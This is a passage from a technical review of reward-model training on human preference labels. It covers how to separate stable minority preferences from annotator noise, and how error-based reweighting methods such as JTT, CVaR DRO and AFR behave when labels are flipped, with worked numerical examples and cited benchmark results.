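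Differences in annotators' error rates count as persistent disagreement, and so does a lasting misunderstanding of the instructions. Saravanan and colleagues similarly note that τ can reflect different scoring criteria or interpretations of the task as well as different values. Having the same annotator label the same pair more times would narrow down the explanation. An annotator with no preference has about a 3% chance of picking B five times in a row, and one who prefers A but picks B by mistake 36% of the time has less than a 1% chance, while one who prefers B and makes no mistakes will always do so.

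The identity also requires each annotator to judge the pair afresh each time. If careless annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, D_same falls to zero and they look like a divided population. If people change their minds between sessions, D_same rises and a real minority preference can look like noise. The time between repeats can therefore shift the estimate in either direction.

Repeats alone can't distinguish careless annotators from occasionally indifferent ones, because both populations have τ = 0 and the same disagreement rates. An option to declare a tie would distinguish them, because careless annotators would never use it and occasionally indifferent ones would use it 36% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats determine τ and that an option to abstain determines α, so a developer needs both repeats and that option to know all three quantities.

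A simulation illustrated this with annotator populations that called for denoising, personalising or asking for more information but had matching values of μ. A rule based on anonymous labels chose the right action about as often as chance. Adding repeats identified the cases for personalising, and adding abstentions identified the cases for asking, but reliably identifying all three kinds of case required both. The simulation follows the theory's own assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about how real annotators behave.

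### Linking labels across different pairs

A developer can also learn about lasting differences between annotators by recording which labels came from the same person, even if nobody sees a pair twice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) assumes that people belong to types, each with its own reward function, and examines what a developer can learn with and without that record.

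They prove that without it, no method can reliably learn which response has the higher average reward across types. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by a reward gap of 1 and the other 20% prefer B by a gap of 6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 58.5% of labels favour A, but B has the higher average reward, by 0.4. If everyone instead preferred A by a gap of about 0.34, the labels would split the same way, but A would have the higher average reward. Each label records which response someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it, so the split cannot reveal a strong minority preference.

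Shirali and colleagues also prove that no M-estimator can use anonymous labels to produce a consistent estimate of how much the reward gap varies between people. A consistent estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. M-estimators, which include most practical training methods, fit a model by minimising an average loss over the examples.

Two labels from each person are enough to overcome this second limit. Let p be the probability that a given person picks A. The developer trains a model to predict, for any two preference pairs, how likely one person is to choose a particular response in both. Applied to a pair matched with itself, the model estimates J₁, the average of p². Applied to the pair and its reversed copy, it estimates J₂, the average of p(1 − p). The two add up to the average of p, so

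variance of p = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

Since m = 2p − 1, τ is four times this variance. In the divided population J₁ = 0.82 and J₂ = 0, so the variance is 0.148 and τ is again 0.59. Shirali and colleagues then divide the variance of p by a factor that converts it, approximately, into a variance of reward gaps. The training data can pair any two labels from one person, and such pairs of labels are much easier to collect than repeats. But if nobody judged the same pair twice, the estimate depends on how well the model generalises from different pairs to identical ones.

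Training on anonymous labels can do fairly well in practice. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with three simulated annotator types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%.

Unanimous labels are informative about the average reward because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of each type's odds. The logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' reward gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss that trains the language model directly is guaranteed to find the best policy for the average reward only if it ignores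 every pair on which the types disagree. Error-based reweighting does nearly the opposite, because it gives more weight to high-loss labels, many of which come from pairs that annotators disagree on.

A ranking of three responses also links labels, because it contains three comparisons by the same person. According to Saravanan and colleagues, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that binary comparisons cannot identify hidden differences in preferences in their setting, but ternary or ranking-based feedback can. "Ternary" means comparing three responses, not adding a third option for ties. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), likewise gives rankings of three or more responses as the condition for identifying annotator types.

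### Recovering groups from anonymous labels

Some mathematical results show how to recover groups of people from anonymous comparisons, which appears to contradict the argument above. These results rely on the assumption that a person's choices on different pairs are related.

Suppose 82% of people firmly rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 18% firmly rank them C, B, A. Then 82% of the labels for each pair match the majority's ranking. If everyone instead shared one set of Bradley-Terry scores, the odds for A over C would be the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C. Each of those is 4.56 to 1, so the odds for A over C would be 20.8 to 1, and about 95% of labels would favour A. Only 82% do, which rules out a single set of scores.

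Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove a general result of this kind for two groups. Each group has its own strength for every item, a for one group and b for the other, and a share p of the labels comes from the group with strengths a. The probability that a label favours item i over item j is then

p · a_i / (a_i + a_j) + (1 − p) · b_i / (b_i + b_j).

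With four items there are six such probabilities but seven unknowns, so the probabilities cannot be expected to determine the groups. With five items there are ten probabilities and nine unknowns, but the equations are nonlinear and could still have several solutions. Zhang and her co-authors used algebraic geometry, and computer algebra to check a specific case, to show that with five or more items there is almost always just one solution, apart from swapping the names of the two groups.

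"Almost always" here means that the mixture is generically identifiable. Exceptions exist, but they form a set of measure zero, like a line drawn on a plane. Fang and colleagues note that an earlier paper constructed such exceptions, so the mixture isn't strictly identifiable, and that many related questions remain open. The 2022 theorem also assumes exactly two groups and perfect knowledge of the choice probability for every pair of items. It doesn't establish how many labels a developer would need to estimate the groups, or whether an efficient method exists.

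A more basic limitation is that different causes can produce the same percentages. In the three-response example, everyone could rank the responses A, B, C and slip on 18% of comparisons, whichever two they were judging. That would also produce 82% on all three pairs. The Bradley-Terry model excludes this possibility by assuming that people slip less often when the gap between two responses is wider, but someone who misclicks or stops paying attention may slip just as often on easy pairs.

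The same ambiguity remains with any number of items. Solving the equations gives two sets of scores and the share of labels that follows each, but the model assumes that each set belongs to a separate group of people. The anonymous labels would have the same distribution if every annotator switched at random between the two sets from one label to the next, perhaps judging carefully most of the time and skimming otherwise.

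Recovering the two sets of scores would still be useful. If every item had the same score in the smaller set, random clicking would be a likely explanation. If the scores were consistently higher for concise answers, for example, that would suggest a more systematic cause, but the developer would still need linked labels to tell whether it was a group's preference or a habit shared by all annotators.

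### Whether open-ended prompts supply the structure

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, used simulations to test whether a model can recover groups of annotators. In one simulation, two annotators compare coffees served at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and the dataset doesn't record who made each comparison. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. A model that assumes two annotators, and correctly describes how each one chooses, recovers both preferences from the same data.

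The coffee example is highly structured. Temperature is a single number, so each comparison also provides information about similar temperatures, and the researchers knew how many annotators there were. They then trained language models on labels from two simulated annotators, one who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones. The single-annotator model produced many medium-length sentences, and this time the two-annotator method failed to separate the preferences. Dumoulin and colleagues call discovering annotator groups a difficult and open problem, and having to know the number of groups in advance an important drawback.

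Annotator identifiers make the task easier, but established methods also rely on shared items. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) count how often each user chose each item and subtract how often the user rejected it. Users of the same type have similar net counts, so the method can group them and fit one Bradley-Terry model per group. When there are about as many items as users, the number of comparisons needed per user grows roughly with the square of the number of types, times logarithmic factors. The proof relies on all users choosing from the same list of items.

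Open-ended preference data rarely meet the conditions of the five-item theorem, because developers usually generate new responses for each prompt, and a response may appear in only one comparison. To meet the conditions for just one prompt, a developer would need five responses and a precise choice probability for all ten pairs. Estimating a choice probability near 82% to within five percentage points takes about 230 labels, so ten pairs would take about 2,300. Even then, the developer would have only estimates, while the theorem assumes exact probabilities.

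The reward model connects different prompts, because a comparison on one prompt affects its scores on others. A developer could assume two scoring functions, one for each group, and hope that the groups' preferences follow recognisable features such as length or tone. The five-item theorem doesn't cover that case, because it gives each item a separate strength. Fang and colleagues say that much of the statistical theory for models combining such features with differences between people remains open. With two scoring functions, a minority that consistently prefers short answers might be recoverable from anonymous data, if the model represents length well and describes annotators' mistakes correctly. A minority whose preferences depend on something the model doesn't represent would still look like noise.

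## How error-based reweighting selects pairs and what it selects when labels are noisy

A developer with one anonymous label per pair can't tell a minority preference from an error, but can easily find the labels a model fails to predict. Several methods for helping neglected groups use those labels as a stand-in for the groups. Researchers developed the three methods below for classifying images and text, on benchmarks whose labels they assumed were correct. To apply them to preference data, a developer would look for misranked pairs instead of misclassified examples.

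### Just Train Twice

The simplest method, JTT, comes from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). In Waterbirds and similar datasets, a network with limited training time or a strong penalty on its parameters tends to learn the shortcut and misclassify examples where the shortcut fails. JTT relies on these errors to find examples that are likely to come from neglected groups.

In the first stage, the developer trains an ordinary model, stops early, and collects the examples it gets wrong as the error set, E. In the second stage, the developer trains a new model on all the data but counts each example in the error set λ times:

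loss = λ × (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E).

The error set depends on when the first model stops training, because a model stopped too early gets almost everything wrong and one stopped too late may get nothing wrong, leaving the set empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data and lower when it trained for fewer or more.

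Liu and colleagues tried several stopping points and values of λ and kept those with the best worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. They chose a λ of 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA, and 6 for the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is that toxic comments more often mention certain demographic groups.

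For preference data, both models would be reward models. The error set would contain every pair for which the first model gives r_chosen < r_rejected, and the second model would minimise the Bradley-Terry loss with those pairs counted λ times. If the first model were as accurate as the reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data, the error set would contain about a third of the pairs.

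### CVaR DRO and automatic feature reweighting

CVaR DRO needs only one model. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, which here means the average loss over the worst-fitted fraction α of the training examples. Training minimises that average:

minimise over models: the maximum over weights q of Σ qᵢ × lossᵢ, where the weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αn).

Here n is the number of examples. Because each weight is capped, the weighted total is highest when the weight is spread evenly over the αn examples with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over these examples, so reducing that average protects every group without identifying the groups.

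In practice, the developer sorts each batch by loss and trains only on the top fraction α. With α = 0.2, only a fifth of the preference pairs would affect each update. Misranked pairs always have a loss above log 2 and correctly ranked pairs always have a loss below it, so whenever the model misranks at least a fifth of a batch, it trains only on misranked pairs.

The third method, automatic feature reweighting or AFR, comes from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023). The developer trains an ordinary model to completion on 80% of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the other 20%. Because the model has not seen those examples, it can't have memorised their labels, so no early stopping is necessary. Each held-out example then gets a weight

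μ ∝ β × exp(−γ × p̂),

where p̂ is the probability the model gave to the example's label, γ controls how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples, and β gives more weight to rarer classes. Finally, the developer retrains only the model's last layer on the weighted examples, with a penalty for moving far from its original parameters.

AFR suits reward models because their last layer is small. The probability p̂ becomes σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and the class factor β drops out because the order in which the dataset lists the two responses doesn't matter. Focal losses work similarly within a single training run, by shrinking the loss on pairs the model already ranks confidently.

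All three methods improved on ordinary training in the classification benchmarks. Worst-group accuracies were as follows, with the figures for AFR from Qiu and colleagues and the rest from Liu and colleagues:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR DRO | JTT | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
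| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 68.7% |

CVaR DRO gained least, and Liu and colleagues suspected this was because it keeps changing which examples it selects. They tested this on Waterbirds by recomputing JTT's error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they recomputed the set every 50 passes and 77.1% when they did so every 10.

### What JTT's error sets contained

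The benchmarks record each example's group, so Liu and colleagues could check which examples JTT had selected. They looked at the worst group, the one on which ordinary training performed worst. The table shows the share of that group in the error set, the group's share of the error set, and its enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst-group examples in the error set | Worst group's share of the error set | Worst group's share of training data | Enrichment |
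|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 times |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 times |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 times |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.6 times |

The error sets included most of the worst group, but at least 80% of each error set came from other groups. The shortcut also misled the model on some of those groups, such as landbirds on water, which were about seven times as common in the error set as in the training data. But waterbirds on water were also overrepresented, by a factor of 2.4, even though the shortcut works for them and the ordinary model classified 96.3% of them correctly. They were common enough in the training data to make up about half of the error set.

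When Liu and colleagues removed those waterbirds from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so including them had helped. They attribute the enrichment to the fact that only 23% of the training images show waterbirds of any kind, which biases the first model against the label "waterbird". Extra weight on correctly labelled waterbirds would help correct that bias. Preference data offers no equivalent benefit because "first response preferred" and "second response preferred" are interchangeable labels.

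Liu and colleagues also replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT's success on Waterbirds therefore depended on how much weight each group received, and hardly at all on which of a group's examples the first model had misclassified.

### The argument for reweighting in three premises

The case for using these methods on preference data can be written as three premises:

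1. Minority pairs get high loss.
2. High-loss pairs are mostly minority pairs.
3. Giving high-loss pairs more weight helps the minority.

The benchmarks support the first premise for shortcut-conflicting examples, since JTT's error sets contained 67% to 97% of the worst group. The premise also holds for minority preferences on pairs where the minority and majority disagree, because the minority's labels have higher loss. Where the two groups agree, the minority's labels have low loss, so error-based methods will not find them.

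The second premise reverses the first, and the reversal depends on base rates. If minority pairs make up a share m of the data, and the model misranks a share a of them and a share b of all other pairs, then

minority share of the error set = m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × b).

The first premise is only about a, the share of minority pairs that the model misranks. Suppose minority pairs are 5% of the data and the model misranks all of them. They will still be less than half of the error set if the model misranks more than 5.3% of the other pairs. A few percent of wrong labels can be enough to push the rate that high.

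*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in classification. Methods like JTT rely on a biased model getting the majority right, so that its errors come mostly from the minority. When labels are noisy, wrongly labelled majority examples dominate the error set. Training the first model with a noise-resistant loss doesn't solve this, because the model's correct predictions on mislabelled examples still count as errors and put those examples in the error set. SELF, one method the paper examines, makes the problem worse by keeping only the examples with the highest loss, which are the most likely to have wrong labels.

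*Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) modifies JTT to make the first model rely more heavily on the shortcut. It gives each training example its own adjustable values, which can absorb a label that the network finds hard to learn, so the network doesn't have to learn it. A 2020 paper on training with noisy labels introduced these values to keep the network from learning wrong labels. The technique can therefore send both hard minority examples and wrong labels to the error set.

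*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which presents a related method, argues that repeatedly selecting high-loss examples favours the minority, because minority examples have consistently high loss during training while the loss on wrong labels is erratic. The paper offers this to explain why its method held up when 10% or 20% of image labels were wrong. Even if this is right, it doesn't help JTT, which takes its error set from a single point in training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports contrary evidence from preference pairs. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose score gaps are easily disturbed by small changes to the model, and wrong labels were overrepresented among those pairs.

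The third premise holds on the benchmarks, where the extra weight goes to correctly labelled examples and a better model can serve every group. It holds less well for minority preferences, because extra weight can't satisfy two groups that want opposite labels on the same pair. Even for pairs that conflict with a shortcut, the benefit depends on which other pairs are in the error set.

### A worked example with 10,000 pairs

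Suppose a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs contains 500 minority pairs, all correctly labelled, and 9,500 majority pairs, 18% of which have flipped labels. A label is flipped if the annotator chose the response they would reject on a careful second look. The first reward model misranks 60% of the minority pairs, 90% of the flipped majority pairs and 5% of the correctly labelled majority pairs. The developer then applies JTT with λ = 6, the smallest value that Liu and colleagues selected.

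| Type of pair | Pairs | Misranked | Share of the error set | Weight in the second stage | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 500 | 300 | 13% | 2,000 | 9% |
| Majority, flipped label | 1,710 | 1,539 | 69% | 9,405 | 44% |
| Majority, correct label | 7,790 | 390 | 17% | 9,738 | 46% |

The model misranks minority pairs nearly three times as often as it misranks majority pairs on average, so the first premise holds. The second fails because minority pairs make up only 13% of the 2,229 pairs in the error set. Even if the model misranked all 500 minority pairs, their share would be only 21%.

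Minority pairs are enriched 2.7 times in this error set, more than the worst group was in MultiNLI. Flipped labels are enriched four times and were more common to begin with, so a developer who measured only the minority's enrichment would wrongly conclude that the method was working.

Reweighting raises the minority's share of the total weight from 5% to 9%, and that of flipped labels from 17% to 44%. Among the majority pairs alone, flipped labels carry 49% of the weight. If the second model fits the same score gap to all these majority pairs, that gap in favour of the correct response falls from about 1.52 to log(9,738 / 9,405), or about 0.03, so the model barely distinguishes between responses that the majority clearly ranks.

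The effect on the minority depends on what its pairs have in common with the rest. Before reweighting, correct majority labels outnumber flipped ones by 6,080. Afterwards, they outweigh them by the equivalent of only 333 pairs, while the minority's weight has grown to the equivalent of 2,000. If the minority pairs are shortcut-conflicting and the labels in both groups favor correct answers, reweighting removes most of the second model's evidence about correctness, including evidence that would have helped on the minority pairs. If the minority's preferences are the opposite of the majority's, the minority now has more influence, because the majority's labels nearly cancel out. Minority accuracy could rise while majority accuracy falls towards chance.

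### Which assumptions drive the result

The fall in the majority's score gap has a simple formula. JTT multiplies the average weight of flipped labels by 1 + 5 × 0.90 = 5.5 and that of correct labels by 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25. The odds of a correct label therefore shrink by a factor of 5.5 / 1.25 = 4.4, and the score gap shrinks by log 4.4, or about 1.48, whatever the flip rate:

new gap = log((1 − f) / f) − 1.48, where f is the flip rate among majority pairs.

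This formula doesn't include the minority's size. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs were minority pairs, they would make up 25% of the error set, but the majority's gap would fall just as far. The fall depends on how often the majority's labels are wrong, as the next table shows with all other assumptions unchanged.

| Flip rate | Minority share of the error set | Minority share of weight | Flipped share of weight | Gap before | Gap after |
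|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 14% | 4% | 4.60 | 3.11 |
| 5% | 25% | 13% | 16% | 2.94 | 1.46 |
| 10% | 19% | 11% | 29% | 2.20 | 0.72 |
| 18% | 13% | 9% | 44% | 1.52 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 11% | 8% | 54% | 1.10 | −0.38 |

At a flip rate of 1%, JTT works roughly as its designers intended. The minority's share of the weight nearly triples, flipped labels remain a small part of the total, and the majority's preferences stay clear. Minority pairs are still only 35% of the error set, so the second premise is false even here, but this does little damage because most of the other misranked pairs are correctly labeled, as in the benchmarks. Flipped labels outnumber minority pairs in the error set once the flip rate passes about 3.5%, and the majority's ranking reverses above about 18.5%.

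A larger λ lowers that second threshold. With λ = 100, the value chosen for Waterbirds, the gap shrinks by 2.72 and the ranking reverses at a flip rate of about 6%. A more accurate first model also lowers the threshold. If the first model misranked every pair with a flipped label and no pair with a correct one, flipped labels would carry 57% of the majority's weight at λ = 6 and a flip rate of 18%, and the second model would rank the wrong response first.

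The 18% error rate is at the high end of what the agreement studies support, because it counts all disagreement between annotators as error. If a stable minority accounted for half of that disagreement, the error rate would be closer to 10%, and reweighting would weaken the majority's preferences without erasing them.

The example also spreads flipped labels evenly over the majority pairs. Pan and colleagues observe that noise in preference data typically depends on the pair, and that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Suppose instead that annotators chose at random on 36% of the majority pairs and made no errors on the others. The first model would misrank about half of these 3,420 near-ties and 5% of the clear pairs, so the error set would have about 2,314 pairs, and 13% of them would again come from the minority. The extra weight would still go mostly to the wrong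 pairs, but it would do less damage. The correct gap for a near-tie is zero, and the clear pairs would contain no flipped labels to amplify, provided the model can tell the two kinds apart.

The example assumes that the 1,710 labels are errors. If they instead expressed a stable minority preference, JTT would select the same pairs, and 83% of the error set would come from one of the two minorities. The second premise would then be true, and the fall in the score gap would bring the reward model close to a tie between the two groups.

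### Whether a validation set would catch the problem

Setting λ to 1 makes JTT the same as ordinary training. Liu and colleagues point out that JTT should therefore do at least as well as ordinary training if the validation set is large enough, because a developer can reject any λ that hurts the worst group. In the example above, a developer who measured accuracy on correctly labelled pairs from both groups would see the majority's accuracy collapse and choose a smaller λ.

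The validation set can be small, but it needs group labels. JTT kept its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with only 119 validation examples. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below ordinary training. Preference datasets rarely record groups, and their validation labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they contain the same errors.

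As a substitute that needs no group labels, Li and colleagues proposed choosing the model whose accuracy differs least between classes. This worked well on their benchmarks, but preference pairs have no meaningful classes. Collecting a small set of carefully checked pairs with known groups is more promising. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) used such a set to choose the weights themselves, and worst-group accuracy dropped only slightly when up to 40% of the remaining labels were flipped.

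### CVaR DRO and AFR on the same pairs

CVaR DRO never reverses the majority's ranking, because it recomputes its selection as the model changes, but it can stop the model from learning any ranking. Take the majority pairs on their own and suppose the model scores them alike. While the correct response is ahead, the flipped labels have the highest loss, so they enter the selected fraction α first and correct labels fill whatever space is left. The best gap is then

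log((α − f) / f) if f is less than α/2, and zero otherwise.

With α = 0.2 and a flip rate of 18%, flipped labels make up nine tenths of the selection, and training shrinks the gap to zero, where both labels have the same loss. At the same flip rate, the gap is 0.58 with α = 0.5, compared with 1.52 under ordinary training. A small α lets the method protect small groups but lowers the flip rate it can tolerate.

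For AFR, suppose 18% of the majority's labels are flipped and the first model gives probability 0.82 to each correct label and 0.18 to each flipped one, as a well-calibrated model would. At γ = 4.4, which nearly balanced the four groups in Waterbirds, each flipped label gets about 17 times the weight of a correct one. Flipped labels then make up 79% of the majority's total weight, and only the penalty on moving the last layer would keep the ranking from reversing. With γ at 2 or below, correct labels would keep more of the majority's weight than flipped ones at any flip rate under 50%, but the minority would gain less. In classification, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 52.9% when 30% of the labels were wrong.

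A better formula for the weights is unlikely to solve this. On CelebA, where the labels were not deliberately corrupted, AFR failed to balance the groups at any value of γ. Blond women outnumber blond men by 14 to 1, and the model predicts both groups poorly enough that the women receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the labels, and it could not balance the groups either. They conclude that no function of the predictions and labels can. Preference pairs pose the same difficulty, since any such function must give equal weight to a flipped label and a minority label with the same predicted probability.

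### What unconstrained robust training converges to

CVaR DRO is one of a family of methods that train a model against an adversary that reweights the training examples, within a limit, to raise the loss. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) analysed a broad class of these methods that set the limit with an f-divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and proved that the apparent robustness largely disappears in classification.

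Their first theorem is that a classifier with a lower error rate than another on the original data also has a lower error rate under the adversary's worst weights, unless those weights already push the error rate to 100%. Under CVaR, for example, if a classifier gets 4% of all examples wrong, the worst 20% of examples include all of those errors and have an error rate of 20%. Minimising the error rate on the worst 20% also minimises the overall error rate, so the adversary doesn't change which classifier is chosen.

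In practice, models train on a smoother loss such as the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a completely flexible model, a solution to the adversarial problem still predicts the most common label for each input, as ordinary training does. They show that with limited data and an ordinary model, any solution also solves ordinary training with a "steeper" loss, which multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that grows with the example's loss. A steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers, and they conclude that it generally does more harm than good in classification.

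This problem arises because the adversary can choose any set of examples. It can put extra weight on a pair's flipped labels, even though no real group of people would produce them. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues restrict the adversary to shifts with a known structure, such as changes in the sizes of groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) relaxes that restriction by allowing any group that a simple rule can pick out, such as images with a certain background. Randomly mislabelled examples share no simple feature, so the adversary can't single them out.

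On preference data, a simple rule could identify the pairs in which the shorter response won. The protection against label noise would be weaker if noise depends on the prompt, as Pan and colleagues suggest. If annotators make most of their mistakes on long technical prompts, a simple rule based on prompt length would find those mistakes.

### Boosting under random label noise

Boosting researchers knew the danger of concentrating on errors long before JTT. A boosting algorithm builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules. It adds the rules one at a time, giving more weight to examples that the current vote gets wrong. An example's margin, m, is positive when the vote matches the example's label and grows as the vote favors that label more strongly. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, weights examples by e^(−m), while the later LogitBoost uses 1 / (1 + e^m). With the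 score gap d in place of m, LogitBoost's weight is 1 − σ(d), the factor that scales each pair's gradient in ordinary reward-model training.

*A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) explains why flipped labels can harm boosting. A good classifier is confident about many examples, and any of those with a flipped label has a large negative margin. At a margin of −4, AdaBoost gives an example a weight of about 55, while LogitBoost's weights never exceed 1. Both algorithms can lower their total loss by becoming less confident about the flipped examples, which may mean moving away from the correct rule.

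Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for AdaBoost, LogitBoost and any other booster that minimises a convex loss of the same general kind. For any such loss and any rate of random label flips below 50%, however low, they construct a dataset that the booster learns perfectly without noise but classifies no better than a coin toss when labels are flipped at that rate.

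The dataset has four examples, all labeled +1, and the classifier scores a point (x₁, x₂) as α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. One point is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ here is a small positive number. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four right. Once some copies of each point have flipped labels, a large α₁ causes a large loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0), because the classifier is confidently wrong about them. The best fit therefore keeps α₁ modest and raises α₂, which raises the score of (γ, 5γ) five times as much as it lowers the score of each point at (γ, −γ). When α₂ exceeds α₁, both points at (γ, −γ) get negative scores, so the classifier gets half of the examples wrong.

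Neither stopping early nor limiting the total size of the voting weights helps. Long and Servedio note that other boosting algorithms, which build a branching structure of rules instead of a single vote, can provably tolerate this noise.

Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, tested boosters on data modelled on this construction. With 10% of the training labels flipped, AdaBoost misclassified 23% of the test examples, judged by their true labels, and a version of LogitBoost misclassified 22%. BrownBoost and RobustBoost, which are designed to put little weight on examples far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, misclassified 0% and 1%. On an easier version of the data with wider margins, AdaBoost's error was only 2%, so severe failure requires a particular arrangement of examples.

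Mansour, Nock and Williamson argued in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) that the convex loss does not cause the failure in Long and Servedio's theorem, although later researchers often summarised the theorem that way. They kept the convex loss and the usual boosting procedure but replaced the weighted vote with more flexible models such as decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, these models learned the best possible predictor at any noise level below 50%. A tree can score each distinct point separately, and since most labels at each point are still correct, each score comes out positive. The conference version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), attributes the failure to linear separators, the class of models that includes weighted votes.

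The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio had already explained that their proof relies on linear models, which must make either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses, and that an unrestricted model could avoid this tradeoff by giving all its predictions equally low confidence.

Reward models are far more flexible than a vote with two weights, so the theorem gives little reason to expect ordinary Bradley-Terry training to fail under random flips. In Long and Servedio's data, most labels at every point remain correct, and a flexible model can recover them. Flexibility does not protect JTT, because its second stage changes the proportions of correct and flipped labels. When flipped labels carry 49% of the majority's weight, a model that fits the weighted labels perfectly will have a score gap of 0.03.

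Boosters that stop fitting badly misclassified examples avoid this, but they would also stop fitting a minority label that is equally far from the model's prediction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a similar tradeoff with preference pairs. It keeps a weight of 1 for every pair the model ranks correctly and adjusts only the weights of misranked pairs, which it treats as possible errors. In the example of 10,000 pairs, the misranked pairs would be the same 2,229 that JTT counts six times, including 300 from the minority.

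## Classification experiments with known groups and added label errors

In the example of 10,000 preference pairs, most of JTT's extra weight went to wrong labels, but that result relied on assumed error rates. Experiments in image and text classification can test it, because researchers know each example's group and can flip a chosen share of the labels. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024. They confirm that selecting the examples a model gets wrong fails when labels are noisy, and they test several remedies. Nearly all of them flip labels at random, so they don't reproduce the way people disagree.

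### How flipped labels affect the worst group

In an early test, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, compared ordinary training with two robust methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. CVaR DRO trains on the highest-loss fraction of examples, while χ²-DRO ignores examples below a loss threshold and weights the rest by how far their loss exceeds it. Both methods did worse than ordinary training, on average and on the worst of four overlapping groups based on race and sex. Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training while their loss fell steadily, so the optimisation was working.

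The researchers then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, the robust methods were stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training performed only slightly worse, but both robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

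The flipping experiment is stronger evidence because the flipped labels are certainly wrong, whereas the 1,000 deleted examples may not have been errors. An ordinary model predicts about 69% of COMPAS outcomes correctly, so many of the deleted examples were probably accurate records of defendants whose behavior was hard to predict. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data are only about as accurate, so their high-loss pairs may not be labeling errors either.

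Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, measured how quickly JTT fails. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA at random and recorded worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
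| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |

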